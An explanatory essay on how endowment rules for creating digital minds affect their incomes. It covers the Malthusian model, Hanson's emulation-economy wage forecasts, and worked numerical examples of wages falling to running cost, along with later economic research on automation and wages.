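# Subsistence-Only Endowment Rules and Malthusian Equilibrium in Economies of Digital Minds

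## What are a digital mind, a subsistence income and an endowment rule?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer and whose interests matter morally in their own right. If such minds can exist, people could copy them like any other program, and a society that included them would need some law on who may create one and on what terms. An endowment is wealth that a creator must give a new mind, and an endowment rule sets how large the endowment must be. The question is how such a rule affects the incomes of the minds living under it.

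In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect that societies would soon limit how fast anyone could reproduce, because otherwise the children would bankrupt any welfare system. A few people willing to create enormous numbers of children they could not support would be enough to cause this.

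They mention two possible remedies. The state could require prospective parents to post a bond before creation, large enough to meet the child's needs, or it could issue reproductive permits by quota. A quota caps the number of births regardless of parents' wealth, whereas a bond lets parents create as many children as they can afford to post bonds for. An endowment rule is similar to a bond, except that the endowment belongs to the child from the start, while a bond is the parent's security against the child's future needs.

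This section begins with babies because Shulman and Bostrom propose to test any arrangement for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for biological minds in the same position. If we would accept limits on reproduction for humans with a debris reactor, then similar limits on minds that can copy themselves need not be prejudice against software.

### Digital minds, existing and expected

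An emulation, also called an em or an upload, is a digital mind made by copying the working structure of a particular human brain. A good copy has that person's memories and skills and can do that person's job. Other digital minds might come from training or design and resemble no human. Shulman and Bostrom think we may owe different treatment to minds built very differently from ours, but they do not extend this to emulations, because emulations are too much like us.

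People disagree about whether any digital mind exists now, mostly because they disagree about machine consciousness. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue in the *Nature* article *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it gets. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks it already is conscious, according to Landymore (2026) in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*. The neuroscientist Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts confident statements on either side. He objects that the *Nature* article defines intelligence as performing functions of any kind, so anything a scientist could measure in a machine counts as more intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness.

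*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the deeper split between biological naturalists, who regard consciousness as a biological phenomenon, and computational functionalists, who think the right computation would produce it in any material. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to weigh such views together. They scored systems on 206 indicators and interpreted the scores from 13 perspectives on consciousness. The evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, now two years old, but not decisively, and it was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot.

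The economic argument doesn't depend on whether digital minds have moral status, because a worker who can be copied cheaply competes with other workers whether or not it feels anything. Moral status determines whether low pay is bad for the copies themselves.

Shiller (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of future numbers in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, and avoids the dispute by counting AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. These systems are candidates for moral concern, but some or all of them might not warrant it. Adding up projections for each use, from virtual friends to simulated people, Shiller reaches a median of 1.34 billion digital minds in 2050. The mean is 12.1 billion, because a few unlikely scenarios contain vast numbers, and a high case that puts every use at its upper limit gives 91.3 billion.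 A 95% interval would span several orders of magnitude.

A second method in the same work estimates the number of digital minds from the supply of chips, and the result depends heavily on how much computation each mind needs. In a moderate scenario for 2045, 0.01% of the world's AI computing capacity goes to digital minds. That supports about 2.2 billion minds if each needs no more computation than a small language model, but about 3 million if each needs as much as a human brain.

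Neither method covers the case that an endowment rule is meant for, in which anyone, including the digital minds themselves, can create more minds. The use-based projections assume that people build digital minds to serve human wants, and people want only so much company or secretarial help. Shiller notes that free agents (AI systems that pursue their own goals) might reproduce if no regulation stopped them, which could lead to very large numbers that the projections do not capture. The 1.34 billion figure is therefore no guide to how many minds there would be in that case.

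### The Malthusian model

Economists have a standard model of what happens when a population can grow faster than its resources. It goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus, who wrote around 1800, and the economic historian Gregory Clark, in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, builds it from three assumptions:

- The birth rate rises with material living standards. Customs about marriage and fertility set how high it is at any given income.
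- The death rate falls as living standards rise.
- Living standards fall as population grows.

The last of these matters most, and it rests on the law of diminishing returns. In Clark's example, a peasant working fifty acres alone keeps cattle or sheep and lets them fend for themselves. A second worker makes it possible to keep milk cows, more workers can grow grain, and still more can tend the land as a garden. Each extra worker raises output by less than the one before because the acreage stays the same, so output per head falls.

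Let N be the population and y the income per person. The birth rate b(y) rises with y, the death rate d(y) falls with y, and y itself falls as N rises. The population grows at the rate b(y) − d(y). Suppose a small population with a high income has 40 births and 30 deaths per thousand people a year. It grows by 1% a year, a rate that would double it in about seventy years. The amount of land stays the same, so income per person falls as the population grows. Lower income means fewer births and more deaths, so growth slows and stops when the two rates are equal. If the population starts out too large, deaths exceed births, the population shrinks and income recovers. In both cases the economy ends at the income y* where b(y*) = d(y*).

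That income is what economists call the subsistence income, and the state in which population has grown until typical income is back at subsistence is the Malthusian equilibrium. Technology has no part in fixing y*. A better plough raises income for a while, the population grows, and in the end there are more people living at the old standard. (How strongly real populations behaved like this before industrialisation is a separate, empirical question.)

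A subsistence income is one at which the population is stable, and Clark warns that it need not leave people on the edge of starvation. The English population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so income was at subsistence at both dates. Yet an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and about nine in 1650. Two pounds a day, roughly 2,400 calories, would have kept the labourer alive and fit for work, so the subsistence wage in 1400 was about nine times that amount.

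This is possible because y* is the point where the birth and death schedules cross, and many things besides hunger can move it. If people marry late and have fewer children at every income, which Malthus called a preventive check, births match deaths at a higher income. People also live longer, because life expectancy in a stable population is one divided by the birth rate. At 33 births per thousand people, life expectancy is about 30 years, and at 20 per thousand it is 50 years. Disease and war also raise incomes, by reducing the population. Clark points out that public relief after bad harvests lowers living standards in the long run, because it saves lives and the population grows.

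### What subsistence means for a copy

A digital mind's subsistence income equals its running cost, which is the yearly cost of the hardware, energy, cooling and upkeep that keep it going. If its income falls below that and nobody makes up the difference, the mind stops running.

Figures that Shiller collects allow a rough calculation of the electricity part of the bill. One of Nvidia's B200 chips draws 1,000 watts, so a year of continuous use takes 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $1,750 at 20 cents each. At its peak the chip performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second at a precision common in AI work, and by one estimate, matching a human brain's abilities takes 1,000 trillion. On those numbers a chip could run four or five minds, for under $400 of electricity per mind per year. The real bill would be higher because chips run below their peak, need cooling, and wear out in five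 to eight years. Copying a particular brain may also take far more computation than matching its abilities. The calculation is only meant to show that the bill depends on engineering, not custom.

The cost of running a digital mind also changes over time. The amount of computation a dollar buys in AI chips has recently grown by about 30% a year, and at that rate the hardware cost of a given mind would halve in under three years. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so any figure for running cost assumes a particular speed.

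The human subsistence income could settle well above what bare survival requires because customs limited births and disease limited population. By default, neither limit applies to digital minds. If there is free entry, meaning that new minds are created as long as creating one more is profitable, then any income above running cost immediately leads to more copies, and any income below it causes some to be shut down. The two schedules in Clark's model therefore meet where income just covers the hardware cost. The economist Robin Hanson forecasts wages near that level in an economy of emulations. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same pressure, with wages falling towards "machine subsistence levels" as natural resources run short, and they expect that population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. They add that a wage sufficient for a machine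 might not keep a human alive.

All of this assumes that nothing restrains copying. A law could limit the copying of digital minds, much as late marriage limited births among English villagers, and an endowment rule is one candidate for such a law.

### Three rules for creating a mind

A subsistence-only rule permits the creation of a digital mind whenever its running cost is covered. The creator can pay this cost from savings or show that the new mind will earn enough to pay it, and owes the new mind nothing more.

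A sufficiency rule requires an endowment large enough for a decent life, at a level fixed above running cost. Lawmakers would define a decent life, which might include time off work, a reserve against unemployment, or money to keep running after the mind's skills are out of date. Shulman and Bostrom's bond could be a sufficiency rule or a subsistence-only rule, depending on how generously one interprets the "needs" of the offspring.

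An equal-share rule requires each new mind to receive the average holding of wealth or resources. This amount goes up when the society gets richer and down when the same wealth is spread over more minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for votes, where a person who makes duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them.

### Wages and income

An endowment adds to a mind's income through the return on what it owns, but does not directly change what the mind can earn by working. Suppose a mind costs $1,000 a year to run and competition has pushed the wage down to exactly that. A mind with no property lives at subsistence. If another mind does the same work for the same wage but also owns $20,000 of capital with a 5% return, its income is $2,000 a year, twice what it needs.

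Classical economists distinguished wages from income per person. David Ricardo, Malthus's contemporary, claimed that wages must always return to subsistence. Income per person, as Clark notes, also includes land rents and returns on capital, so it can be much higher than the wage. In a market economy the wage equals what the last worker adds to output, which under diminishing returns is less than the average output per worker. If ten workers on a piece of land produce 120 units and the tenth adds only 8, each earns a wage of 8. Wages then total 80, and the remaining 40 goes to the landowner as resource rent. Each worker's income is 12 if the ten own the land in equal shares and 8 if someone else owns it.

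## Why do forecasts of a brain-emulation economy predict wages near running cost?

An emulation that owns nothing lives on its wage, so its standard of living depends on how far competition pushes that wage down. Hanson (1994) works this out in *If Uploads Come First* by following one worker's decision.

### The lawyer who is offered a copy

The worker is a contract lawyer who is already an emulation, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, Hanson supposes that she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and that the original keeps everything the two can't both have, such as her job, her spouse and the painting on her wall. The copy starts with only the lawyer's skills and memories and whatever money someone gives it.

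She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. In Hanson's account this comes down to whether the copy's wages, plus the interest on its initial endowment, would cover some minimum standard of living. If w is the yearly wage, E the endowment, r the interest rate and m the minimum income she would accept, she agrees when

w + rE ≥ m

Nothing here requires E to be positive. If the wage is well above m, the copy can start life in debt, having borrowed the price of its own brain and body, and still find life worth living while it pays the money back. (This is an obvious difficulty for any rule that relies on endowments.)

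In a hypothetical example, contract lawyers earn $50,000 a year, and one of them will agree to be copied if the copy has at least $10,000 a year to live on. Each copy needs a new brain and body, which cost $100,000, and borrows the money at 5%. The first copy would have $45,000 left after paying $5,000 in interest, so the lawyer agrees. She agrees to more copies for the same reason, but they all compete for legal work, and the wage falls. She stops when it reaches $15,000, because at any lower wage a new copy would have less than $10,000 after interest.

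Real people would have feelings about copies of themselves. The lawyer might like their company but dislike competing with them for work. Hanson thinks such feelings would change the income at which the lawyer stops copying herself, but that she would still stop at some income.

Many emulations, perhaps most, would refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but Hanson's argument still holds because copies of one willing emulation can fill any number of vacancies. In an ordinary labour market, a person who will work for very little barely affects the general wage, because they can take only one job. Suppose that 99 out of 100 emulated lawyers refuse to make copies for less than $40,000, and the last one will do it for $15,000. The last one keeps copying after the others have stopped, clients hire the cheaper copies, and the other 99 must accept about $15,000 or leave the law. There are now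 more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them are copies of one person. The wage for the whole trade ends up near the lowest that any one capable emulation will accept.

A footnote adds a condition. There must be enough willing emulations that they can't conspire to keep their wages high.

The same reasoning applies to trades in which no emulation is trained. If the wage exceeds someone's minimum by enough to cover the cost of training, and a lender will advance the money, that person can make copies to learn the job. Hanson allows for some delays. Early emulations would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, and new workers need time to learn from colleagues. He also notes that copies of one person think alike, which might remain a disadvantage in creative work.

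Hanson describes two levels at which wages could stop falling. The higher is the wage below which almost no capable emulation thinks copies are worth making. The lower is subsistence, where emulations can't live on less because a poorer life would reduce their productivity so much that they couldn't pay even for that. He grants that few people today whose emulations would be productive would work for subsistence wages, so with present-day preferences wages would stop at the higher level. He expects them to fall further because minds that copy readily would come to dominate the population. The story of the lawyer therefore explains only the fall to the higher level, and the forecast of wages near running cost also depends on this claim about selection.

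### Machines that first help workers and then replace them

Machines have mostly raised wages so far, and a forecast that they will lower them has to explain why. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, tries to do this with a standard growth model. A machine complements human labour when it does one job better and so makes the other jobs worth more. It substitutes for human labour when it takes over a job that a human did. The simplest version of the model has both effects in one equation:

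Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by about α%. Labour has two parts, L = H + U, where H is human work and U is the work of machines intelligent enough to replace a human.

While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers and U is zero. The wage is αY/H, so it rises as cheaper computers raise output per person. Eventually the yearly cost of a machine worker drops below the human wage, and investors start building them. After that, the wage can't stay above that cost, because investors would build more machine workers.

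That yearly cost depends on the price of computers and how fast it is falling. Suppose a computer that can do one person's work costs $10,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices are falling at about 35% a year, halving every two years. The owner needs the machine to earn roughly $4,000 a year to cover $500 in interest and $3,500 in lost value. Two years later, the same machine costs $5,000 and needs to earn only $2,000 a year. The wage falls too, for machines and humans alike, since either can do the work.

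The economy booms while this happens. With parameter values that Hanson calls conservative, output grows by 4.3% a year before machine workers arrive, doubling every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months. The number of machine workers grows even faster, at the growth rate of output plus the rate at which computer prices fall. Their number would double about every ten months, and output per worker would halve every two years. Population in this model outgrows an economy growing ten times as fast as ours, whereas Malthus described population catching up with slow improvements in farming.

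A second version of the model replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. Jobs differ in how much better humans are at them, and computers first take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. If a human is worth three computers in the next job to be automated, the human wage is three times the rental price of a computer. This multiple rises as computers take jobs where the human advantage is larger, so human wages can keep rising for a long time while computers get cheaper. But if the human advantage is limited, human wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

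The change could be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, that output per human grows by 22% a year, and that the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th.

Human wages could also keep rising if the owners of capital highly value services that only humans can provide, such as being waited on by a real person. This would not raise the machines' wages.

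### The forecast in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects that by the time people have scanned 1,000 humans to make competing emulations and found 1,000 useful tweaks to those minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. A wage "near running cost" could therefore be two or three times that cost.

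In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Robin Hanson divides the wage for each type of job into three components. The main one is the cost of renting and running enough hardware for an emulated brain. The second is the cost of training an emulation for the job, divided by the number of trained copies. If it costs $1 million to train a lawyer, that is $1,000 for each of a thousand copies but only $1 for each of a million. The third is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the same type of job. Anyone considering a job that another emulation already does knows that their arrival will lower the wage, so they need to expect some margin to make the training worthwhile.

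Copying removes most of the wage premium for being smart or healthy, according to a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in his Econlib review. Gifted lawyers earn more than other workers today because they are scarce, but when anyone can copy the best lawyer, the best are as plentiful as any other kind of worker. Employers then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers no longer cost more.

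Sleep and leisure also cost money, because an emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for the whole day. Hanson told io9 that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends has a third of the hardware cost per hour of work, and he expects most workers to be such short-lived copies. If their costs set the hourly wage, an emulation that rested for sixteen hours a day would need about three times that wage to break even.

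According to the Econlib passage, the forecast also assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new job openings, and that emulations have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

The first is less demanding, because a handful of willing people can supply a whole trade. The second is harder to judge, because copies of the same person might find it unusually easy to trust one another. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies would centralise the decision about how many to make, in order to control prices. He also accepts that governments could prevent low wages through strong global coordination to regulate copying, although he thinks this would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

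He says he asks what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it. An endowment rule would be such an effort, so the forecast is a baseline for measuring a rule's effect and can't by itself show that a rule would fail.

### A numerical example

The numbers in this simple model are illustrative. Suppose the supply of land, energy and materials is fixed, running a mind costs 1 a year, and there are 1 million minds, each earning a wage of 10 a year. Half of all output goes to wages, and the other half goes to the owners of the resources as rent.

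The simplest equation with these properties is a Cobb-Douglas production function, the same form as Hanson's. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also uses it, to argue that AI able to do human work in general could push human wages below subsistence. With N minds, and labour and resources given equal weight, output is

Y = 20 million × √(N / 1 million)

The wage is what one more mind adds to output, which here is half of output per mind:

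w = 10 × √(1 million / N)

Four times as many minds produce twice as much, and each earns half as much.

| Number of minds | Wage | Total output | Output per mind | Total resource rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 20 million | 20 | 10 million |
| 4 million | 5 | 40 million | 10 | 20 million |
| 25 million | 2 | 100 million | 4 | 50 million |
| 100 million | 1 | 200 million | 2 | 100 million |
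| 400 million | 0.5 | 400 million | 1 | 200 million |

At the start, a new mind costs 1 a year to run and earns 10, so anyone who can share in its earnings stands to make a large profit. With free entry and no required endowment, people keep creating minds until the wage falls to 1, at a population of 100 million. By then total output has risen tenfold, from 20 million to 200 million, while output per mind has fallen from 20 to 2.

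A human population growing by 1% a year would take more than 450 years to increase a hundredfold, while a software population that doubled every week would take less than seven weeks, since a hundredfold increase is a little under seven doublings.

At 100 million minds, all wages, which equal half of the economy's output, go toward keeping the minds running. A reader of another of Caplan's Econlib posts asked what the emulations would produce and for whom. Hanson replied in the comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, structure and communication.

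Better technology has the same effect as the better plough in Clark's model. If every mind became twice as productive, the wage would jump from 1 to 2 and then fall back to 1 as the population grew to 400 million. Cheaper hardware, however, lowers the wage. If running cost fell to 0.5, the population would also reach 400 million, but each mind would earn 0.5. Wages likewise fall along with computer prices in Hanson's growth model.

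The example also shows how loose the phrase "near running cost" is. A wage of 4, the top of Hanson's range, corresponds to 6.25 million minds, and a wage of 1 to sixteen times as many. A human who needed 5 a year could live on wages only until there were 4 million minds, after just two doublings.

Suppose that one family of copies controls the whole labour supply and wants the largest total surplus over running cost. It stops at 25 million members, each earning 2, because an extra copy would reduce its relatives' earnings by more than it gained for itself. Under free entry, the person who creates a copy ignores that loss, because it falls mostly on other people's copies. The forecast therefore depends on the assumption that nobody has organised to restrain competition.

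### Bostrom's and Shulman's versions

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing growth rates. Average income has risen for the last two centuries because the world economy has grown faster than the population. Population growth has been limited because most people don't want as many children as they could support, and because a couple can have only about one child a year, who takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Uploading removes the biological limit, because a copy is an adult from the start. Bostrom thinks such a population could double in days or less, faster than any economy could grow. Without social limits on reproduction, average income would fall until people could no longer afford to reproduce often.

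Bostrom's claim is stronger than Hanson's because it concerns average income, which includes rent as well as wages. In the numerical example, output per mind is still 2 when the wage reaches 1. Output per mind falls to 1 only when there are 400 million minds, and by then a mind earns a wage of 0.5, half of what it costs to run. For the population to grow that large, owners of resources would have to want copies for their own sake, enough to spend their rent on copies that can't pay for themselves. Hanson's lawyer needs only a lender who wants a return. A weak desire for offspring would therefore do more to prevent Bostrom's outcome than Hanson's.

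Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he expects human wages to fall to around the price of machine substitutes if these are cheap and arrive quickly in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. He also expects that if new minds draw on a common pool of resources when they are created, the population will grow until resources limit it. The summary adds that this could be avoided if offspring received resources from their parents instead, which is close to an endowment.

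In the example above, running cost stays at 1 however many minds there are. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, lets the price of computing change as well. If renting a computer costs less than a skilled emulation can earn, people make more copies of it. Competition for computers then raises rents, and competition for work lowers wages, until under perfect competition the wage just covers an emulation's rented hardware, bandwidth and other necessities.

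Minds could therefore be living at subsistence long before there are 100 million of them. If there is only enough hardware for 25 million, the wage is 2, and minds competing for the hardware bid up its rent until running a mind also costs 2. The minds keep nothing, and the owners of the hardware collect twice what it costs to provide. As Shulman and Bostrom note, people can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for its manufacture, so this profit eventually disappears. The rent and the wage both fall to 1, and the minds are no better off. A hardware shortage slows the growth in numbers but doesn't protect the incomes of minds that have to rent.

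The agreement between these writers is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Shulman takes the wage argument from Hanson's papers, and Shulman and Bostrom also cite Hanson. Both works add to the mechanism but don't test it against separate data.

### Caplan's conditional agreement

Caplan's view is more telling because he is a critic of Malthus. In the Econlib review, he calls the Malthusian model of human populations "a colossal failure for centuries", but he thinks it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software. Five years earlier, also at Econlib (2011), he summed up a conversation with Hanson as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." The slogan refers to the economist Julian Simon, whose work Hanson cites for the idea that knowledge grows faster when there are more people.

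Caplan expects wages to fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, because the machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for human workers. Humans would still live well because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots would have only their wages. If a million humans owned all the resources in the numerical example, their rent would rise from 10 to 100 each as the number of minds grew from 1 million to 100 million. Humans without assets would receive none of this rent, and Hanson told io9 that they "may or may not get charity from other humans."

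Caplan agrees with Hanson on the economics but on very little else. In his longer critique at Econlib, he calls an age of emulations "astronomically unlikely". He rejects Hanson's estimate that the emulation economy would double every month, citing zoning, shortages of key natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks. He says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present annual growth rate.

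The wage forecast doesn't depend on that dispute. In the numerical example, the resources and the technology never improve, and the wage still falls to running cost. Bottlenecks would slow the building of hardware too, so wages might take decades to fall instead of months, but they would end at the same level.

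## Under what conditions would wages or incomes stay higher?

Wages fall in the numerical example because the number of minds grows while the supply of land, energy and materials stays the same. Wages would fall more slowly, or not at all, if those resources mattered less to production, if technology or new territory kept pace with copying, or if the minds limited their own numbers. Even when wages fall to running cost, incomes can stay above it because somebody collects the rent on those resources.

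### How much do fixed resources matter?

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett considers whether AI workers could avoid lowering wages by building new factories and roads instead of sharing the existing ones. Wages would stay the same if land and equipment doubled along with the number of workers, because output would double too. Barnett argues that wages would fall because nobody can duplicate the land, and doubling only workers and equipment would less than double output. Equipment could also be a bottleneck for a while, since the American railway network would take far longer to double than the world's computing power. Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below what a human needs to live is one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

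The economist Philip Trammell, in the essay *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, asks what has to be true for this to happen. Full automation here means that machines can make everything people consume, and can do it more cheaply than human workers do now. If a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker, the possible cases fit one formula:

Y = (AK + BL)^s

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of human workers, and A and B are their productivities. The exponent s measures returns to scale, meaning how output responds when machines and workers increase together. The wage depends on s:

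- If s = 1 (constant returns), the wage is always B, however many machines there are.
- If s = ½ (decreasing returns, because something like land is scarce), the wage halves each time the total amount of work quadruples.
- If s = 2 (increasing returns, perhaps because a bigger economy allows more specialisation), the wage rises as machines multiply.

Under constant returns, a worker's wage stays where it was even when a robot can do the same work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The kilowatt-hour becomes valuable because it can now do that work, so the owners of power plants get rich. Robots are then like extra people who arrive with their own equipment. Trammell therefore thinks a premise is missing from the common argument that nobody will pay a decent wage for work a robot can do for the price of a kilowatt-hour.

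If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for human workers, human wages usually rise under constant returns, because plentiful machines make the remaining human contribution worth more. However, Trammell adds that if machines become very productive on their own, their owners may stop investing in the tools that people work with, and human wages can then fall towards zero even without a shortage of land.

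Barnett commented under the essay that these were almost exactly his own conditions, so the two differ mainly over how likely the conditions are. Trammell and Korinek (2023) report in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not appreciably rising. They also report that the world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Trammell therefore treats constant returns as a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's.

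This seriously challenges the numerical example, which gives resources half of all output. If their share were a constant 5%, the population would have to become 100 billion billion times larger, rather than 100 times larger, before the wage fell from 10 to 1.

But the share could not stay at 5% for that long. Every mind needs some energy, and if energy use rose somewhat more than 5,000-fold, it would take all the sunlight that reaches the ground. Trammell and Korinek note that if the economy can't easily do without a fixed resource, the resource's share of output eventually rises towards 100%. So today's low share is a good reason to think that crowding would start slowly, but it is of little use for predicting how far crowding would eventually go.

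They also give a condition for human wages to rise when some resource is fixed and all progress consists of better machines. The share of output that doesn't go to the fixed resource must be larger than ρ, a measure of how well machines replace people. If the resource gets 5% of output, human wages rise as long as ρ is below 0.95, so humans would only need to be slightly different from machines. A copy and its original are perfect substitutes, with a ρ of 1, so their wage falls however small the resource's share is.

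### Which results apply to copies?

Most of this research concerns humans who compete with machines that someone else owns. Some of it covers only the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), for example, models human workers who lose their jobs between 2026 and 2030 and look for new ones. The long-run results are more useful here, but a human and a copy can earn the same wage and have very different amounts left after expenses.

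Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the point at which machines can do them all. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | What happens to human wages |
|---|---|
| Automation continues at its traditional pace and never finishes | They keep rising, with output growing about 2% a year |
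| Full automation within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks to humans | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 as capital accumulates |

Human wages survive in the first and last cases because some tasks still need a human. An emulation with a suitable body can do whatever its original could, so no task would still need a human, and only the two cases of full automation apply to copies.

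In those two cases, the wage ends up equal to what a machine worker produces. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative values, that is 0.5 units of output a year, while interest and wear on the machine come to only 0.14. The owners can reinvest the difference, and the economy grows by 18% a year. This growth can't continue when Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to the model. People then build machines until one more adds only enough to cover its interest and wear, and the human wage falls to that level, which would be 0.14 with the same values. This is the Malthusian equilibrium again, though Korinek and Suh built their model for a different purpose.

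Trammell has criticised Korinek and Suh's calibration because the low wage they find without a fixed resource depends on how they extend today's production function to full automation. Other extensions would give almost any wage, and Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the one they chose. The result with a fixed resource depends less on this choice, because in that case the cost of a machine worker determines the wage.

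Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about humans. Even when AI can do every job, computing power is still scarce, and a person who does a job frees the computing power that a machine would have used. In the long run, people in jobs that machines also do earn the value of the computing power they free. If that computing power would cost $30,000 a year to rent, the wage is $30,000 a year.

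Restrepo also shows that average wages end up higher than before AGI, although labour's share of total income falls to zero. In the proof, a small group of workers could leave and produce things without AI. They could still earn their old wages, so a competitive economy must pay them at least as much to stay. Restrepo points out that the argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the group has to compete with data centres for land and energy, it might not be able to earn its old wages.

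An emulation doing the same job would also earn $30,000, but it needs the computing power that hiring the human would save. If it rents that computing power at the market price, it pays $30,000 and has nothing left. Restrepo's result is therefore good for humans but compatible with every emulation living at subsistence. Owning hardware matters even under constant returns. On Korinek and Suh's figures, a mind that rented its hardware would pay its entire output of 0.5 in rent, while one that owned it would keep 0.36 after interest and wear.

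In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI that perfectly replaces labour lowers its own rental price along with the human wage, so owners earn less from each machine as the number of machines grows. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that under constant returns, the highest wage that any degree of automation can produce depends only on capital per worker. Copying digital minds adds workers, so it lowers this maximum unless capital grows at least as fast.

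### Can technology or new territory keep up?

Better technology raises wages as long as it outpaces copying. In the numerical example, productivity has to rise by about 41% each time the population doubles to keep the wage from falling. That would be easy for a human population that doubles every seventy years, but a software population that doubled every week would need that improvement every week.

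Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, because AI would speed up research as well as add workers, but he doesn't think it could do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Territory has a stricter limit. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 17*, one reader suggested that people could stay ahead of the Malthusian trap by spreading through the universe faster than their population grew. Another replied that the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilisation can occupy at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. If resources are spread evenly, the amount within reach is proportional to t³, and its growth rate is

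3t² / t³ = 3/t

After 100 years of expansion at the speed of light, resources are growing by 3% a year, and after 1,000 years by 0.3%. Any constant rate of population growth eventually exceeds the growth rate of resources. A population that grows by 1% a year has more resources per head every year until year 300, when resource growth, 3/t, falls to 1%. After that its resources per head decline, and by year 1,000 they are about a thirtieth of their peak. A population that doubles every week reaches the turning point after about 30 days, long before its ships could reach another star.

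Once wages had fallen to the cost of running a mind, the population could grow only as fast as its resources, so it would not keep doubling. There would still be more minds every year, all living at subsistence.

### Families of copies that limit their numbers

Minds might also agree to make fewer copies. Hanson calls all the emulations copied from one human a "clan" and expects them to trust their clan more than people today trust their families or identical twins. Clans would negotiate pay for their members. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, describes groups of copies that act as one economic unit. Such a group must be able to support every member it adds, and it can run a few members faster instead of making more.

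In the numerical example, a single family that controls the whole labour supply stops at 25 million members, each earning 2. Suppose instead that k families of equal size each choose the number of copies that maximizes their own surplus, given what the others do. An extra copy lowers everyone's wage, but the family that makes it bears only 1/k of that loss. With a running cost of 1, the wage is 1 / (1 − 1/(2k)).

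| Number of families | Wage | Total number of minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 25 million |
| 2 | 1.33 | 56 million |
| 5 | 1.11 | 81 million |
| 50 | 1.01 | 98 million |
| 1,000 | 1.0005 | 99.9 million |

Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. If they all competed for the same work without an agreement, they would earn almost nothing above running cost. A reviewer of Hanson's book asks whether "near subsistence" means 50% above it or 1%, and thinks Hanson hints at 50%. In this model, fifty families bring the margin down to 1%, and it is below 50% even with only two rivals. Clans that specialised would face fewer rivals, but customers could often switch to a different kind of worker, which would limit what a specialist could charge.

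The families could do better by agreeing to stay at 25 million minds between them, but an extra copy would then cost 1 and earn almost 2. If an outsider with the same skills ignores the agreement while the families keep to it, the outsider does best by making about 29 million copies, which lowers the wage to about 1.36. Those copies earn a larger total surplus than the families' 25 million minds. If the outsider's copies have no loyalty to one another and keep copying themselves, the wage falls to 1.

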